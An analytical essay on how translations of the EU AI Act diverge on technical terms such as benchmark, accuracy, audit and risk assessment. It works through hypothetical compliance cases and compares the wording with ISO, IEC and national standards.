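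The French text uses "état de la technique" in Article 55 and adds "généralement reconnu" (generally recognised) in Article 8. French law has no equally well-known three-level scale, so French readers have less reason to find Article 8 puzzling. But the French term is familiar from patent law, where it means everything available to the public before an inventor files an application. The European Patent Convention uses "Stand der Technik" and "state of the art" in the same sense.

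The Act requires protocols that reflect the present state of the field, so an outdated test does not comply merely because somebody once published it. The patent meaning would make no sense as a standard for testing, because it would cover both a method described yesterday in an obscure conference paper and one that everybody abandoned in 2015.

English also uses "state-of-the-art" as an adjective, which the German and French versions translate differently from the noun. Under Article 10(5), providers that process sensitive data to correct bias need "state-of-the-art" security measures, translated as "modernsten" (most modern) in German and "les plus avancées" (the most advanced) in French. Taken literally, the superlatives would mean the best measures in existence, a stricter standard than "Stand der Technik". Since English uses the same expression for the noun and the adjective, a court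 would probably expect current and effective measures rather than the single best product.

**Standardised protocols.** The French version of Article 55 calls the protocols and tools "normalisés", a word related to "norme", the term for a technical standard. A French provider might conclude that it cannot properly evaluate a model until a standards body has published a suitable test. The German version uses "standardisiert" for the protocols and "Norm" for harmonised standards, which avoids this confusion.

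The French provider cannot wait for a harmonised standard. Article 55(2) lets it rely on a code of practice until one is published, which assumes that it already has a duty to comply. "Standardised" more plausibly means that the provider follows a fixed written procedure, so that others can repeat the test and compare the results. This can conflict with "state of the art", because the newest attacks rarely have a settled procedure. A sensible test plan would combine a fixed set of tests with a record of exploratory attacks.

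### Benchmarks in Slovenian

In AI research, a benchmark is usually a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2025), the draft of 12 December 2025, changes the Slovenian term from "merila uspešnosti" (performance criteria) to "referenčne vrednosti" (reference values). Besides recital 111, the correction affects these provisions:

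- Article 51(1)(a), under which benchmarks help to establish whether a model has high-impact capabilities
- Article 51(3) and recital 173, on the Commission's power to supplement the benchmarks
- Article 66(g), on the AI Board's contribution to developing benchmarks
- Article 68(3)(a)(ii), on the scientific panel's work on ways to evaluate models
- Annex XIII, point (e), which includes benchmark results among the criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk

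Neither Slovenian term fully matches the technical meaning of "benchmark". On a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, for example, the leading model might solve 420 (84%) and a Slovenian provider's model 410 (82%). The criterion is mathematical reasoning, the reference value is 84%, and the benchmark is the 500 problems together with the scoring rules.

A provider looking for "performance criteria" might list the abilities it considers important and judge its model against them. This would not show whether the model matches the most advanced ones, which is the comparison the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities requires. The term "reference values" makes the comparison clearer, but it could lead the provider to copy the 84% figure from a leading developer's website without testing its model on the same problems under the same conditions. If the leading model had five attempts at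 each problem and the Slovenian model only one, the two percentages would not be comparable.

The duty is the same under both wordings because Article 51 requires appropriate technical tools and methodologies, and a comparison under different conditions is not an appropriate method. The correction mainly helps providers whose models are below the computing threshold.

The draft does not mention Article 15(2), under which the Commission encourages the development of benchmarks for high-risk systems. The Slovenian text of that article either used "referenčne vrednosti" from the start or still uses another term. If it still uses another term, the correction would leave "benchmark" with two Slovenian translations, the kind of inconsistency it was meant to remove.

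The French version of Article 58(2)(i) translates the related word "benchmarking" as "étalonnage des performances", but "étalonnage" usually means calibrating an instrument against a known standard. A sandbox engineer could read this as an instruction to adjust the AI system until it gives the right results, when the aim is to measure how well it performs. The German version uses the English word "Benchmarking".

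### Accuracy and precision

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. In *Do Differences in the Language Versions of the AI Act Lead to Different … Interpretations?*, Adrian, Doan Dang, Evert and colleagues (2025) used corpus analysis, the systematic study of how words are used across a body of text, to examine how the official versions treat these two terms. They note that the law, at about 80,000 words in German, is hard to keep consistent across 24 languages, and they ask whether the differences affect technical requirements and legal assessments.

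The French text uses "exactitude" and "robustesse" for "accuracy" and "robustness" in Article 13, but "précision" and "solidité" in Article 58(2)(i). The Spanish text uses "precisión" and "solidez" in Article 15. "Précision" and "precisión" are reasonable everyday words for accuracy, but in machine learning they are also the names of a different measurement, which English calls precision.

For a classifier, a system that sorts cases into groups, the two measurements are:

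- accuracy = correct decisions ÷ all decisions
- precision = correct positive decisions ÷ all positive decisions

Suppose a public authority uses an AI system to find people receiving a benefit they are not entitled to. The provider tests it on 10,000 past claims, 200 of which were ineligible.

| | System flags the claim | System does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 150 | 50 | 200 |
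| Eligible | 250 | 9,550 | 9,800 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The system decided 9,700 of the 10,000 claims correctly, so its accuracy is 97%. But only 150 of the 400 claims it flagged were ineligible, so its precision is 37.5%, and most of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. The system would pass if the provider had set a minimum accuracy of 95%, but fail if the provider had set a minimum precision of 80%.

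High accuracy can mean little when the cases of interest are rare. A program that never flagged anyone would be useless, but it would be right about all 9,800 eligible claims and so reach 98% accuracy, which is higher than the real system's.

Precision can also mislead. A very cautious system might flag only 20 claims, 19 of them correctly. Its precision would be 95%, but it would miss 181 of the 200 ineligible claims. A Spanish provider that took "precisión" in its technical sense and measured nothing else could therefore approve such a system.

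The Act does not require either measurement by name. Davenport's *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act* quotes the English text of Article 13, which requires the instructions for use to state "the level of accuracy, including its metrics". The German text also refers to "Metriken", and the French to the "indicateurs utilisés" (indicators used). The provider would not need to name its metrics if "accuracy" already meant one particular formula. Under Article 9(8), the metrics must also suit the system's intended purpose.

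"Accuracy" in Article 15 is therefore better read as correctness in a general sense, and the provider must choose suitable ways to measure it. In this example, the provider should report both precision and the share of ineligible claims that the system finds, because wrongly flagged people may lose money they need. Reporting only the 97% would be inadequate under either the English or the Spanish text.

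The translation can still affect what companies do. A buyer in Madrid who sees "precisión: 97%" on a data sheet may believe that 97 out of 100 flagged claims are ineligible, when the true figure is between 37 and 38. A provider can prevent this by printing the formula next to the percentage in every language.

### Robustness

A robust system keeps working when conditions change. Engineers would recognise the French "robustesse" at once. "Solidité" and the Spanish "solidez" are less specific and could suggest the product is well built. The difference in meaning is smaller than for accuracy, since neither word names a different measurement.

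Even in English, "robustness" has different meanings in the EU AI Act and in machine learning. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the terms used in each. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both adversarial and non-adversarial causes of failure. In the Act, robustness under Article 15(4) concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, while deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity in Article 15(5).

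An engineer who learned the word "robustness" from research on manipulated inputs may therefore run only attacks when a test plan calls for it. For the benefits system, a test under Article 15(4) might instead use a new application form that puts the applicant's income in a different place. If the new form caused the system to flag another 100 eligible people, its accuracy would fall only from 97% to 96%, but its precision would drop from 37.5% to 30%. A provider that measures robustness by accuracy alone could dismiss the change as minor.

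## Audits and quality management checks

Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, building, testing and monitoring its products. Most providers of Annex III systems check these procedures themselves under Annex VI. They verify that the procedures satisfy Article 17, examine their technical documentation, and confirm that they designed and developed the system as documented.

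An outside organisation, called a notified body, assesses some biometric systems under Annex VII. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, says a provider needs this procedure when it has no relevant harmonised standards or common specifications to apply. Parts of Annex VII also apply to AI in the regulated products that remain in Section A of Annex I. Since the 2026 amendment, these parts have included the quality management checks and audits.

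### The steps in Annex VII

Suppose a company in Maribor, Slovenia, makes a face-recognition system that spots banned fans at stadium entrances. Under the English text in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the check has six steps:

1. The company applies to a notified body of its choice. It submits its quality procedures and the technical documentation for every AI system they cover.
2. The notified body assesses whether the procedures satisfy Article 17 and gives reasons for its decision.
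3. It examines the technical documentation, with full access to the training, validation and testing data where it needs this. It can demand more evidence or more tests, and if the company's own tests do not satisfy it, it runs tests itself.
4. If the system complies, the notified body issues a certificate. If the training data caused a failure, the company must retrain the system before applying again.
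5. The company reports planned changes to the procedures or the system, and the notified body decides whether they need a new assessment.
6. The notified body carries out periodic audits to make sure that the company maintains and applies its procedures, and gives it an audit report. It may run additional tests on certified systems during these audits.

Annex VII uses "audit" only for step 6. If the Maribor company advertises its system as "audited" as soon as it has its certificate, the word refers to an assessment and an examination, because no audit has taken place yet.

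The German wording below is from the Council of the EU's text of May 2024, and the French is from the parallel text.

| Activity | English | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check of the quality procedures (point 3.2) | assessed | bewertet | évalué |
| Check of changes to the procedures (3.4) | examination | Prüfung | examen |
| Check of the technical documentation (4.3) | examined | geprüft | examinée |
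| The notified body's own tests (4.4) | tests | Tests | essais |
| Later checks (5.3) | audits | Audits | audits |
| Report on the later checks (5.3) | audit report | Prüfbericht | rapport d'audit |

The three versions match closely, except that the German version calls the report from an "Audit" a "Prüfbericht" (examination report). It also uses "prüft" (examines) in Annex VI, where the provider examines its own documents. A German project plan that lists only a "Prüfung" (examination) therefore doesn't specify whether the company or the notified body does the work.

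Different verbs can describe the same check. The overview in point 2 uses "examines" for the notified body's check of the quality management system, while point 3.2 uses "assesses" for the same step. The Spanish text reproduced in Hernández López's *Anexo VII. Conformidad fundamentada en la evaluación del sistema de gestión* similarly uses "se examinará" (will be examined) in the overview, under a title containing "evaluación".

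In Slovenian, confusion is more likely to come from guidance than from the Act. The Council of the European Union's Slovenian text calls conformity assessment "ugotavljanje skladnosti" (establishing conformity), but a guide from the Jožef Stefan Institute, a research institute in Ljubljana, has the heading "Presoja skladnosti". Slovenian quality managers use "presoja" for an audit, whereas in Article 31 of the Act it means a person's independent judgement. A reader of the guide could expect an auditor's visit even where Annex VI lets the provider do the whole assessment.

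No language version specifies how often the audits take place. The German "regelmäßig" normally means "regularly", but German lawyers also use it for "as a rule", which would allow a notified body to skip audits in unusual cases. The English "periodic" and the French "périodiquement" exclude that reading. The purpose of the audits also rules it out, since a notified body has to return to confirm that a company still follows its procedures.

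### Access to the model

The most significant translation difference in Annex VII concerns the notified body's access to the AI model. Under point 4.5, the notified body can get access on a reasoned request if it needs it to assess conformity. The English text also requires that other reasonable means of checking have been "exhausted and have proven to be insufficient". The Council of the EU's French text likewise uses "et" (and), but the German uses "oder" (or).

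Suppose the notified body suspects that the stadium system makes more mistakes with darker-skinned faces, and the company's data are not enough to confirm or rule this out. The notified body could still test the system from outside by feeding it photographs. Under the English text, it must do this before asking for the model. A German notified body might argue that the data have already proved insufficient and ask for the model at once.

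The German text also refers to *all* other reasonable means, which weakens that argument. The notified body would have to explain why outside tests could not answer the question, and if they could not, they would hardly count as reasonable means under the English text either. Point 4.5 also makes access subject to the law on trade secrets, which supports treating access as a last resort. A court would probably apply the English and French rule, but a German provider may receive a request for access earlier and should check the wording in the Official Journal before refusing.

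Several smaller differences could mislead someone preparing for an audit:

- German point 3.2 once has "Qualitätssicherungssystem" (quality assurance system) for the quality management system. Quality assurance is usually only one part of quality management, but the same sentence refers to all the requirements of Article 17.
- French point 3.3 requires the provider to keep its approved procedures "adapté" (adapted), where the English has "maintained". The provider still has to report any intended change under point 3.4, so it cannot adapt them freely.
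- German point 5.2 opens premises where design, development "und" (and) testing take place. The French has "ou" (or), which clearly includes a separate test laboratory. An audit would miss much of the work if a company could close a building simply because its designers sat elsewhere.
- When bad training data lead to a refusal, the English text requires comments on the "quality data" and the German on the "Qualitätsdaten". The French refers to "la qualité des données" (the quality of the data), which makes better sense, because the decision must explain what was wrong with them.

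The 2026 amendment creates one gap. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, point 5 on audits applies to regulated products, but the only part of point 4.6 that applies to them is its fifth paragraph, on retraining. Point 5.3 allows additional tests on systems that have a certificate issued under an earlier paragraph of point 4.6. On a literal reading, a notified body could therefore audit the maker of a medical device but not run those tests. The law on medical devices may allow tests anyway.

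### "Audit" and "Prüfung"

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit. The heading of the article on these audits is "Independent audit" in English, "Audit indépendant" in French and "Unabhängige Prüfung" in German, according to a comparison by EMR (2022), a German institute for media law. The German versions therefore use "Prüfung" in the DSA and "Audit" in the AI Act, while the English and French versions use "audit" in both.

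The German choice matches how the two professions use the words. "Prüfung" is the word for the audit of a company's accounts, while German quality managers call their inspections "Audits". The DSA column below follows the German text of the law, the European Union's *Verordnung (EU) 2022/2065 des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2022).

| | DSA, Article 37 | AI Act, Annex VII, point 5.3 |
|---|---|---|
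| Auditor | An organisation that the platform hires | A notified body |
| Subject | Whether the platform met its duties under Chapter III and its commitments under codes and crisis protocols | Whether the provider maintains and applies its quality procedures |
| Frequency | At least once a year | Periodic, with no fixed interval |
| Independence | No related non-audit services for 12 months before and after; no more than ten years in a row; no fees that depend on the result | Independent of the provider, its competitors and others with an economic interest in the system; no part in its design, development, marketing or use; no consultancy that could compromise independence |
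| Evidence | All relevant data and premises, and answers to questions | Premises, all necessary information and additional tests |
| Result | A positive, positive with comments, or negative opinion | An audit report for the provider |

The platform must publish the DSA report within three months of receiving it, although it may remove confidential information. If the opinion is not positive, the platform has one month to say how it will act on the auditor's recommendations or justify not following them. According to the Council of the European Union's German text on these audits, they give the public and regulators an independent assessment. Annex VII does not require anyone to publish the audit report.

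The two audits also support different conclusions. A positive DSA opinion means the auditor found that the platform complied with the duties the auditor examined, and the report must explain anything the auditor could not check. A positive audit result under the AI Act means the provider still follows its approved procedures. This is weaker evidence about any particular AI system unless the notified body also ran tests.

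The level of assurance is the degree of confidence behind an auditor's conclusion. Firms that audit platforms generally give "reasonable assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets detailed rules for their work. Annex VII of the AI Act does not specify a level of assurance. VDE expects a forthcoming standard, prEN 18285, to help notified bodies apply the annex consistently.

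A provider could use the wrong form because the German word "Prüfbericht" is used for both AI Act audits and platform audits. The European Commission's *Anhänge der Delegierten Verordnung (EU) …/... der Kommission* (2023) contains a template for a platform's "Prüfbericht". This template has no role in an AI Act audit, but a German search for the term may well find it first.

The German wording could also affect which auditors count as independent. The DSA bars auditors who have recently provided "non-audit services" ("prüfungsfremde Leistungen" in German) on the same matters. Suppose a notified body has audited a platform's quality procedures for an emotion-recognition system, and the platform now wants to hire it for its DSA audit. In English, the earlier work was clearly an audit, so the ban would not apply. A German lawyer could argue that the work was an "Audit" and not a "Prüfung", so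 the ban does apply.

The purpose of the ban favours the English reading, because an independent inspection does not create the conflict of interest that paid advice would. But the next rule in the list, on the ten-year limit, refers to audits "gemäß diesem Artikel" (under this article), so the drafters may have meant only DSA audits throughout. This situation will be rare, and a platform can avoid the question by hiring another firm.

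### The missing design checks in Slovenian

Article 17(1) lists what a provider's quality management system must contain. In English, point (b) covers design, design control and design verification, while point (c) covers development, quality control and quality assurance. According to the Council of the European Union's draft correction of September 2025, the Slovenian point (b) named "razvoj, nadzor kakovosti in zagotavljanje kakovosti" (development, quality control and quality assurance), which belong in point (c). The draft replaces them with "zasnovo ter nadzor in preverjanje zasnove" (design, and control and verification of the design).

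An auditor working from each text would have asked the Maribor company for different records.

| Slovenian point (b) | Activity | What the auditor would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | Development | Coding and training procedures, and records of each version |
| Before correction | Quality control | Results of checks on finished versions, and a list of defects |
| Before correction | Quality assurance | Evidence that staff follow the procedures, such as internal reviews |
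| After correction | Design | The main design choices and the reasons for them |
| After correction | Design control | Who approved the design and each later change to it |
| After correction | Design verification | Evidence that the design meets the requirements set for it |

Suppose the designers decide that the stadium gate should lock automatically whenever the system finds a match. The programmers build this correctly, and the finished system passes every quality check because it does what the design requires. Point (b) of the old text gave the auditor no reason to ask who approved the automatic lock, or whether anyone had considered that the system might mistake a fan for someone else.

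The draft corrects point (b) but not point (c), so the Slovenian list most likely had the same three activities in both points and omitted design. The translators probably did not swap the two points, because correcting only point (b) would then have left design in both.

Other provisions helped more. Article 17(1)(d) requires examination, test and validation procedures before, during and after development, and a check before development would naturally cover the design. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe the main design choices and the reasons for them, so a notified body would see these when it examined the documents, but it would not necessarily see how the company approves or controls design changes. The best evidence on that point is Annex VII, which in English, German and French describes the quality management system as one for "design, development and testing".

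Under uniform interpretation, Slovenian providers therefore always had to include design procedures. These procedures do not need to be in force until December 2027 at the earliest, but a company that wrote its quality manual from the 2024 text should add them now. A notified body in Ljubljana that prepared its checklist from the same text has the same gap and might not notice the company's omission.

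The draft also replaces "popravni ukrepi" with "korektivni ukrepi" for "corrective actions" throughout the Slovenian text. Quality managers already use the new term for removing the cause of a problem, while the old one could suggest only repairing the result. If the stadium system confuses two fans, deleting the false match is a repair, and finding out why the system made it is a corrective action. Neither everyday meaning fully describes the provider's duty under the Act, which can include withdrawing or recalling the system.

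Official guidance can also differ between languages. The English guide to quality management from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, gives the number of the forthcoming quality standard as prEN 18228, while the Spanish guide gives it as prEN 18286. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* confirms that the Spanish number is correct. An auditor who ordered the standard using the number in the English guide would get the wrong one.

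### The language of documents and certificates

The AI Act has separate language rules for the documents in an audit, and none at all for some of them.

| Document | Language |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the notified body | No fixed language, but the notified body must be able to understand it |
| Documentation that an authority requests to check the system (Article 21) | An official EU language that the member state indicates and the authority easily understands |
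| Quality procedures and audit report | No fixed language in Annex VII |
| Certificate (Article 44) | A language that the authorities in the notified body's country easily understand |
| EU declaration of conformity (Article 47) | A translation that the authorities easily understand in each country where the provider sells the system |

The language requirement is least certain for the audit report. Article 21 covers documents that show compliance with Section 2 of Chapter III, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Section 3. A French authority could demand the stadium system's test results in French under Article 21, but its power to demand the Slovenian audit report in French is less clear. The company and the notified body should agree on the report's language in their contract.

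A notified body's certificates count throughout the EU, so the company does not need a second one to sell its system in France. Before the body starts work, its home country notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if an accreditation certificate supports the notification, and two months otherwise.

To sell to a French stadium, the company gives the certificate's number in its declaration of conformity and has the declaration translated. It also uploads a scanned copy of the certificate to the EU database. No rule requires a translation of the certificate itself, so the copy a French official finds there may be in Slovenian.

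That certificate confirms compliance with the regulation, which has the same meaning in Slovenia and France. If the notified body missed something because of a translation error in the Act, the French authority does not have to accept a lower standard. It can investigate the system, and the notified body may have to restrict or withdraw the certificate.

The 24 language versions of the Act are equally authentic, but a certificate has one original, and a translation ordered by the company cannot change it. This matters most for the conditions that a notified body may attach to the certificate. The Slovenian word "nadzor", for example, appears in the Act's terms for human oversight, quality control and market surveillance. If the certificate is valid only with "nadzor" by trained staff, a French translator has to decide whether the staff must watch the system at work or check its results afterwards.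 A stadium using the system should ask the notified body which it meant before admitting spectators.

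## Risk in the law and in technical standards

The AI Act requires providers to manage risks, but they take most of the method from technical standards, which are definitions and procedures agreed by specialist bodies. The Act's translators and the standards' translators work separately, so both texts can be translated correctly and still use the same word for different activities. A company that relies on both may then leave out part of its risk management.

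### Two definitions of risk

Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk more broadly in ISO 31000, its general standard on risk management, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO (2022) repeats this definition in its current risk vocabulary, ISO 31073, and notes that the effect can be positive, negative or both.

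Risk can fall under one definition and rise under the other. A bank that has developed its own credit-scoring system might raise the score applicants need for a loan. Its yearly losses on bad loans fall from €3 million to €2 million, but it now wrongly refuses 500 people a year instead of 200. If the bank's only objective is to limit its losses, its risk in the ISO sense has fallen. Under the Act, the risk has risen because more people suffer economic harm.

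The bank could remove the conflict by making fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives. ISO allows objectives of any kind, including health and safety. But it leaves the choice to the organisation, whereas Article 9 of the Act requires providers to consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The Act's definition also comes from technical standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *International Electrotechnical Vocabulary* (2013) defines risk in almost the same words, which it takes from Guide 51, a guide to writing safety standards. ISO's *Risk management* (2009), the earlier vocabulary known as Guide 73, describes its terms as broader than those of Guide 51, which covers only safety. Product safety engineers will therefore find the Act's definition familiar, but corporate risk managers may not.

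A company can use the Act's definition of risk within an ISO process. ISO 31073 concerns the risks that organisations themselves face, and its introduction states that specialised terms may have to replace its own.

### Words for harm

The German version of Article 3(2) uses "Schaden" for "harm", the Dutch uses "schade" and the Italian uses "danno". These are all everyday words for damage of almost any kind. The Spanish version uses "perjuicio" and the French uses "préjudice", which lawyers associate more closely with a loss someone has suffered.

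Many French lawyers distinguish "dommage", the injury itself, from "préjudice", its consequences for the victim. A broken leg is a "dommage", and the resulting pain and lost wages are a "préjudice". The IEC's French vocabulary uses "dommage" for harm. The French version of the Act uses "préjudice" in its definition of risk. Its definition of a serious incident uses "atteinte" for harm to health and "dommage" for harm to property or the environment.

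This could matter for an AI system that controls a reservoir and kills the fish in a river that nobody owns. The loss is clearly a "dommage", but a French lawyer might ask whose "préjudice" it is and leave it out of the risk file. The rest of the Act does not support such a narrow reading, so the French word does not reduce the duty. Article 1 lists environmental protection among the Act's aims, and recital 5 in the European Parliament and Council's *Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), the German text, covers material and immaterial harm, including psychological, societal and economic harm. Societal harm, like the loss of the fish, has no single victim.

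The gap between the Act and the safety standards is wider. The IEC defines harm as "physical injury or damage to persons, property, and livestock". A recruitment tool that rejects qualified women causes no physical injury or property damage, so an engineer who recognises the Act's formula for risk but takes the meaning of "harm" from the safety vocabulary could conclude that the tool poses no risk. The IEC's French definition also differs slightly from its English one because it expressly includes damage to people's health.

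In French, "risque" can mean either a risk or a hazard (a potential source of harm), as the IEC explains in a note. An electric shock hazard, for example, is a "risque de choc électrique". A French provider might therefore list a "risque de discrimination" and believe it has described a risk when it has only named a hazard. Under Article 3(2), it must also consider how probable and how severe the discrimination would be.

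### What a risk assessment includes

In ISO's vocabulary, a risk assessment has three steps. The definitions below come from *Gestión del riesgo* (2015), a translation of Guide 73 by the Cuban standards body, the Oficina Nacional de Normalización.

1. Risk identification: finding, recognising and describing risks, including their sources, the events that could occur, and the causes and possible consequences of those events.
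2. Risk analysis: understanding the nature of a risk and determining its level, based on the consequences and how likely they are.
3. Risk evaluation: comparing the results of the analysis with criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable or tolerable.

The organisation sets the criteria before the assessment and treats the risk afterwards, for example by removing its source or making its consequences less severe.

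In the safety vocabulary, the same work has two parts, because "risk analysis" already includes identifying hazards. In both systems, evaluation is the last step of assessment.

Article 9 of the Act follows a similar sequence for high-risk systems. The provider identifies and analyses known and foreseeable risks, estimates and evaluates those that may arise in use, and then adopts measures against them. In this article, the German version translates "evaluation" as "Bewertung" and the French version as "évaluation", and both terms match the standards.

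Elsewhere, the German version uses "Risikobewertung" for "risk assessment", and the French version uses "évaluation des risques". For example, Article 73(6) requires a provider to include a risk assessment in its investigation of a serious incident. In the German and French standards, these terms refer only to the last step of a risk assessment.

### The terms in German, French and Spanish

German standards use the terms consistently. DIN's *Risikomanagement* (2018), the German standards body's edition of ISO 31000, uses "Risikobeurteilung" as the heading for the whole process (section 6.4). The subsections include "Risikoidentifikation", "Risikoanalyse" and finally "Risikobewertung".

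The German version of the Act follows the custom of EU legislation rather than that of the standards. *Risk Assessment*, a page of definitions from many countries collected by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, quotes the EU's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities. The directive defines "Risikobewertung" as the whole process of determining the nature and extent of a risk, and its French version defines "évaluation des risques" in the same way. But the German version of EU machinery law uses "Risikobeurteilung", as the standards do, so a manufacturer of machines with AI may find both words in the laws that apply to it.

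French standards have changed their terms for risk assessment over time. In 2009, Guide 73 already used "appréciation du risque" for the whole process and "évaluation du risque" for its last step, but the French title of IEC's *Risk management* (2009), a standard on assessment techniques, had "évaluation des risques". The title of the next edition, CENELEC's *Risk management* (2019), has "appréciation du risque", and ISO (2018) also uses this term for the whole process in the French ISO 31000. However, ISO's *Adaptación al cambio climático* (2021), a standard on climate risks, still has "évaluation des risques" in its French title.

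Switzerland's civil protection office reverses the French ISO terms. Its 2013 glossary, which Fraunhofer quotes, uses "évaluation" for the whole process and "appréciation" for one part of it. Fraunhofer also quotes a Czech cybersecurity glossary that defines risk assessment, in English, as identification, analysis and "risk assessment".

The Spanish terms depend on the edition. ICONTEC's *Gestión del riesgo. Principios y directrices* (2011), Colombia's translation of the 2009 standard, uses "valoración" for the whole process and "evaluación" for the last step. ISO's *Gestión del riesgo* (2018), the official Spanish translation of the next edition, swaps the two words. The Cuban Guide 73 translates the terms in a third way.

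| Text | Whole process | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| ISO, English | risk assessment | risk evaluation |
| DIN, 2018 | Risikobeurteilung | Risikobewertung |
| ISO Guide 73, French, 2009 | appréciation du risque | évaluation du risque |
| Swiss glossary, French, 2013 | évaluation des risques | appréciation des risques |
| Colombian edition, 2011 | valoración del riesgo | evaluación del riesgo |
| Cuban edition, 2015 | apreciación del riesgo | evaluación del riesgo |
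| ISO, official Spanish, 2018 | evaluación del riesgo | valoración del riesgo |

A manager in Madrid who asks a supplier in Bogotá for a "valoración" expects only a comparison of the risk with criteria. If the supplier's manual dates from 2011, the supplier will deliver a full risk assessment. If the manager asks for an "evaluación" instead, the same supplier could deliver only the comparison. The second mistake is worse because it leaves part of the assessment undone.

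Companies in Spain are in a better position than those in Germany. *CTN 307*, a committee page of the Spanish standards body UNE, lists the 2018 edition of ISO 31000 as in force, and that edition uses "evaluación" for the whole process. A Spanish team that applies this meaning to the Act will do all the steps, though it might repeat the identification and analysis unnecessarily under Article 9, where "evaluación" means the later step.

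### A German file with only the last step

A hypothetical company in Dresden sells an AI system that decides how long traffic lights stay green for pedestrians. In 2028 the lights change while a woman in a wheelchair is still crossing, and a car seriously injures her. The company's investigation must include a "Risikobewertung" under Article 73(6).

The investigation team looks up this word in the German ISO 31000, finds section 6.4.4 and files a one-page comparison of the failure rate with the company's limit. The lights changed too early at 40 of the last 2 million crossings, or 1 in 50,000. The limit is 1 in 20,000, so the team concludes that the risk is acceptable.

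| Step in the standard | What the file needs | What the team filed |
|---|---|---|
| Risikoidentifikation | Why the lights changed too early, who else this could affect, and what could happen to them | Nothing |
| Risikoanalyse | How often the error occurs for different groups of pedestrians, and how severe their injuries could be | One error rate for all pedestrians |
| Risikobewertung | A comparison of each result with suitable criteria | A comparison of the overall rate with the company's limit |

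If the team had identified the causes, it would have found that the cameras often fail to recognise wheelchairs, and it would have analysed wheelchair users separately. They made 10,000 of the crossings, and 36 of the 40 errors involved them. That is a rate of about 1 in 278, which is 72 times the company's limit. The rate for everyone else was about 1 in 500,000. The original comparison was arithmetically correct, but it did not show the danger that had caused the accident.

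The file also does not explain where the limit of 1 in 20,000 came from. Under ISO 31000, an organization sets its risk criteria before the assessment, so the file is missing preparatory work rather than a fourth step of the assessment.

Someone who reads the standard from the beginning would be unlikely to make this mistake, because an evaluation needs the results of an analysis. The mistake is more likely if the team starts from a form headed "Risikobewertung", or if other colleagues did the earlier steps and nobody put their work in the file.

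The joint drafting guide's advice to read undefined terms in their technical sense does not help here, because the English text would then require the whole process and the German text only the last step.

The context of Article 73(6) makes the intended meaning clear, because the provider can't choose the right corrective action without knowing the cause. The article must be interpreted the same way in every language, so the German provider must carry out all three steps. The same confusion could affect the duty to assess systemic risks under Article 55. A company can avoid it by giving each step its own heading in the file, whatever the document is called.

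### Who translates standards

Standards have fewer official versions than the Act, and translations often appear later or not at all.

ISO's official languages are English, French and Russian, although it publishes many standards only in English or in English and French. National standards bodies usually produce the other translations. Germany's DIN published its edition of ISO 31000 in October 2018, eight months after the original.

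For Spanish, ISO's risk management committee set up a special task force in 2017 to unify the terms. The task force, with members from 11 countries, including Spain, Colombia and Mexico, translated ISO 31000. AENOR, a Spanish certification company, expected the common text to let all Spanish-speaking countries adopt identical standards. According to ISO's *Gestión del riesgo* (2022), the Spanish edition of ISO 31073, a group representing 17 countries, including Cuba, validated that translation. It came out in 2024, two years after the English original.

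The terms could change again. ISO's catalogue page *Risk management* lists a committee draft of the third edition of ISO 31000, which will replace the 2018 edition. Companies should therefore record which edition and language they used.

European standards come from CEN, which covers most fields, and CENELEC, which covers electrical engineering. The two work together on AI. Their standards have official versions in English, French and German. If a member organisation translates a standard into its own language and notifies the joint management centre, the translation has the same status as the official versions.

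Members must adopt European standards nationally, but they do not have to translate them. The Slovak edition of the 2019 standard on assessment techniques has a Slovak title page, but its text is in English. A Slovak engineer may therefore read the Act's duties in Slovak and the method for meeting them in English, with nothing to show which terms correspond.

### Standards for the AI Act

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the Act, due by April 2025. They missed the deadline, which was one reason the EU postponed the rules on high-risk systems.

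Two of the planned standards, prEN 18228 on risk management and prEN 18286 on quality management, concern the duties discussed here. The letters "pr" mark a draft. The quality management draft went out for public comment in October 2025, and CEN and CENELEC aimed to complete the main standards by the end of 2026. A completed standard has no legal effect under the Act until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, so a provider should check for the citation as well as the standard's publication.

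Three international standards are already available:

| Standard | Subject | Published |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management systems for organisations that develop or use AI | December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Assessing the impact of AI systems on people and society | May 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems | July 2025 |

These standards were not written to implement the Act. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 may show that a company is well organised, but it does not replace a conformity assessment.

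ISO/IEC 42001 also organizes assessment differently from the Act. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, and requires separate assessments of risk and of the AI system's impact on individuals and society. Much of what the Act calls risk will therefore be in the impact assessment. A company that submits only its ISO "risk assessment" to an authority could leave out harm to the public, even if it has translated every term correctly.

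### When a standard and the Act disagree

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request to support EU laws. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but once it is cited in the Official Journal, Article 40 of the AI Act gives providers that follow it a presumption of conformity. Authorities must then presume that those providers have met the legal requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

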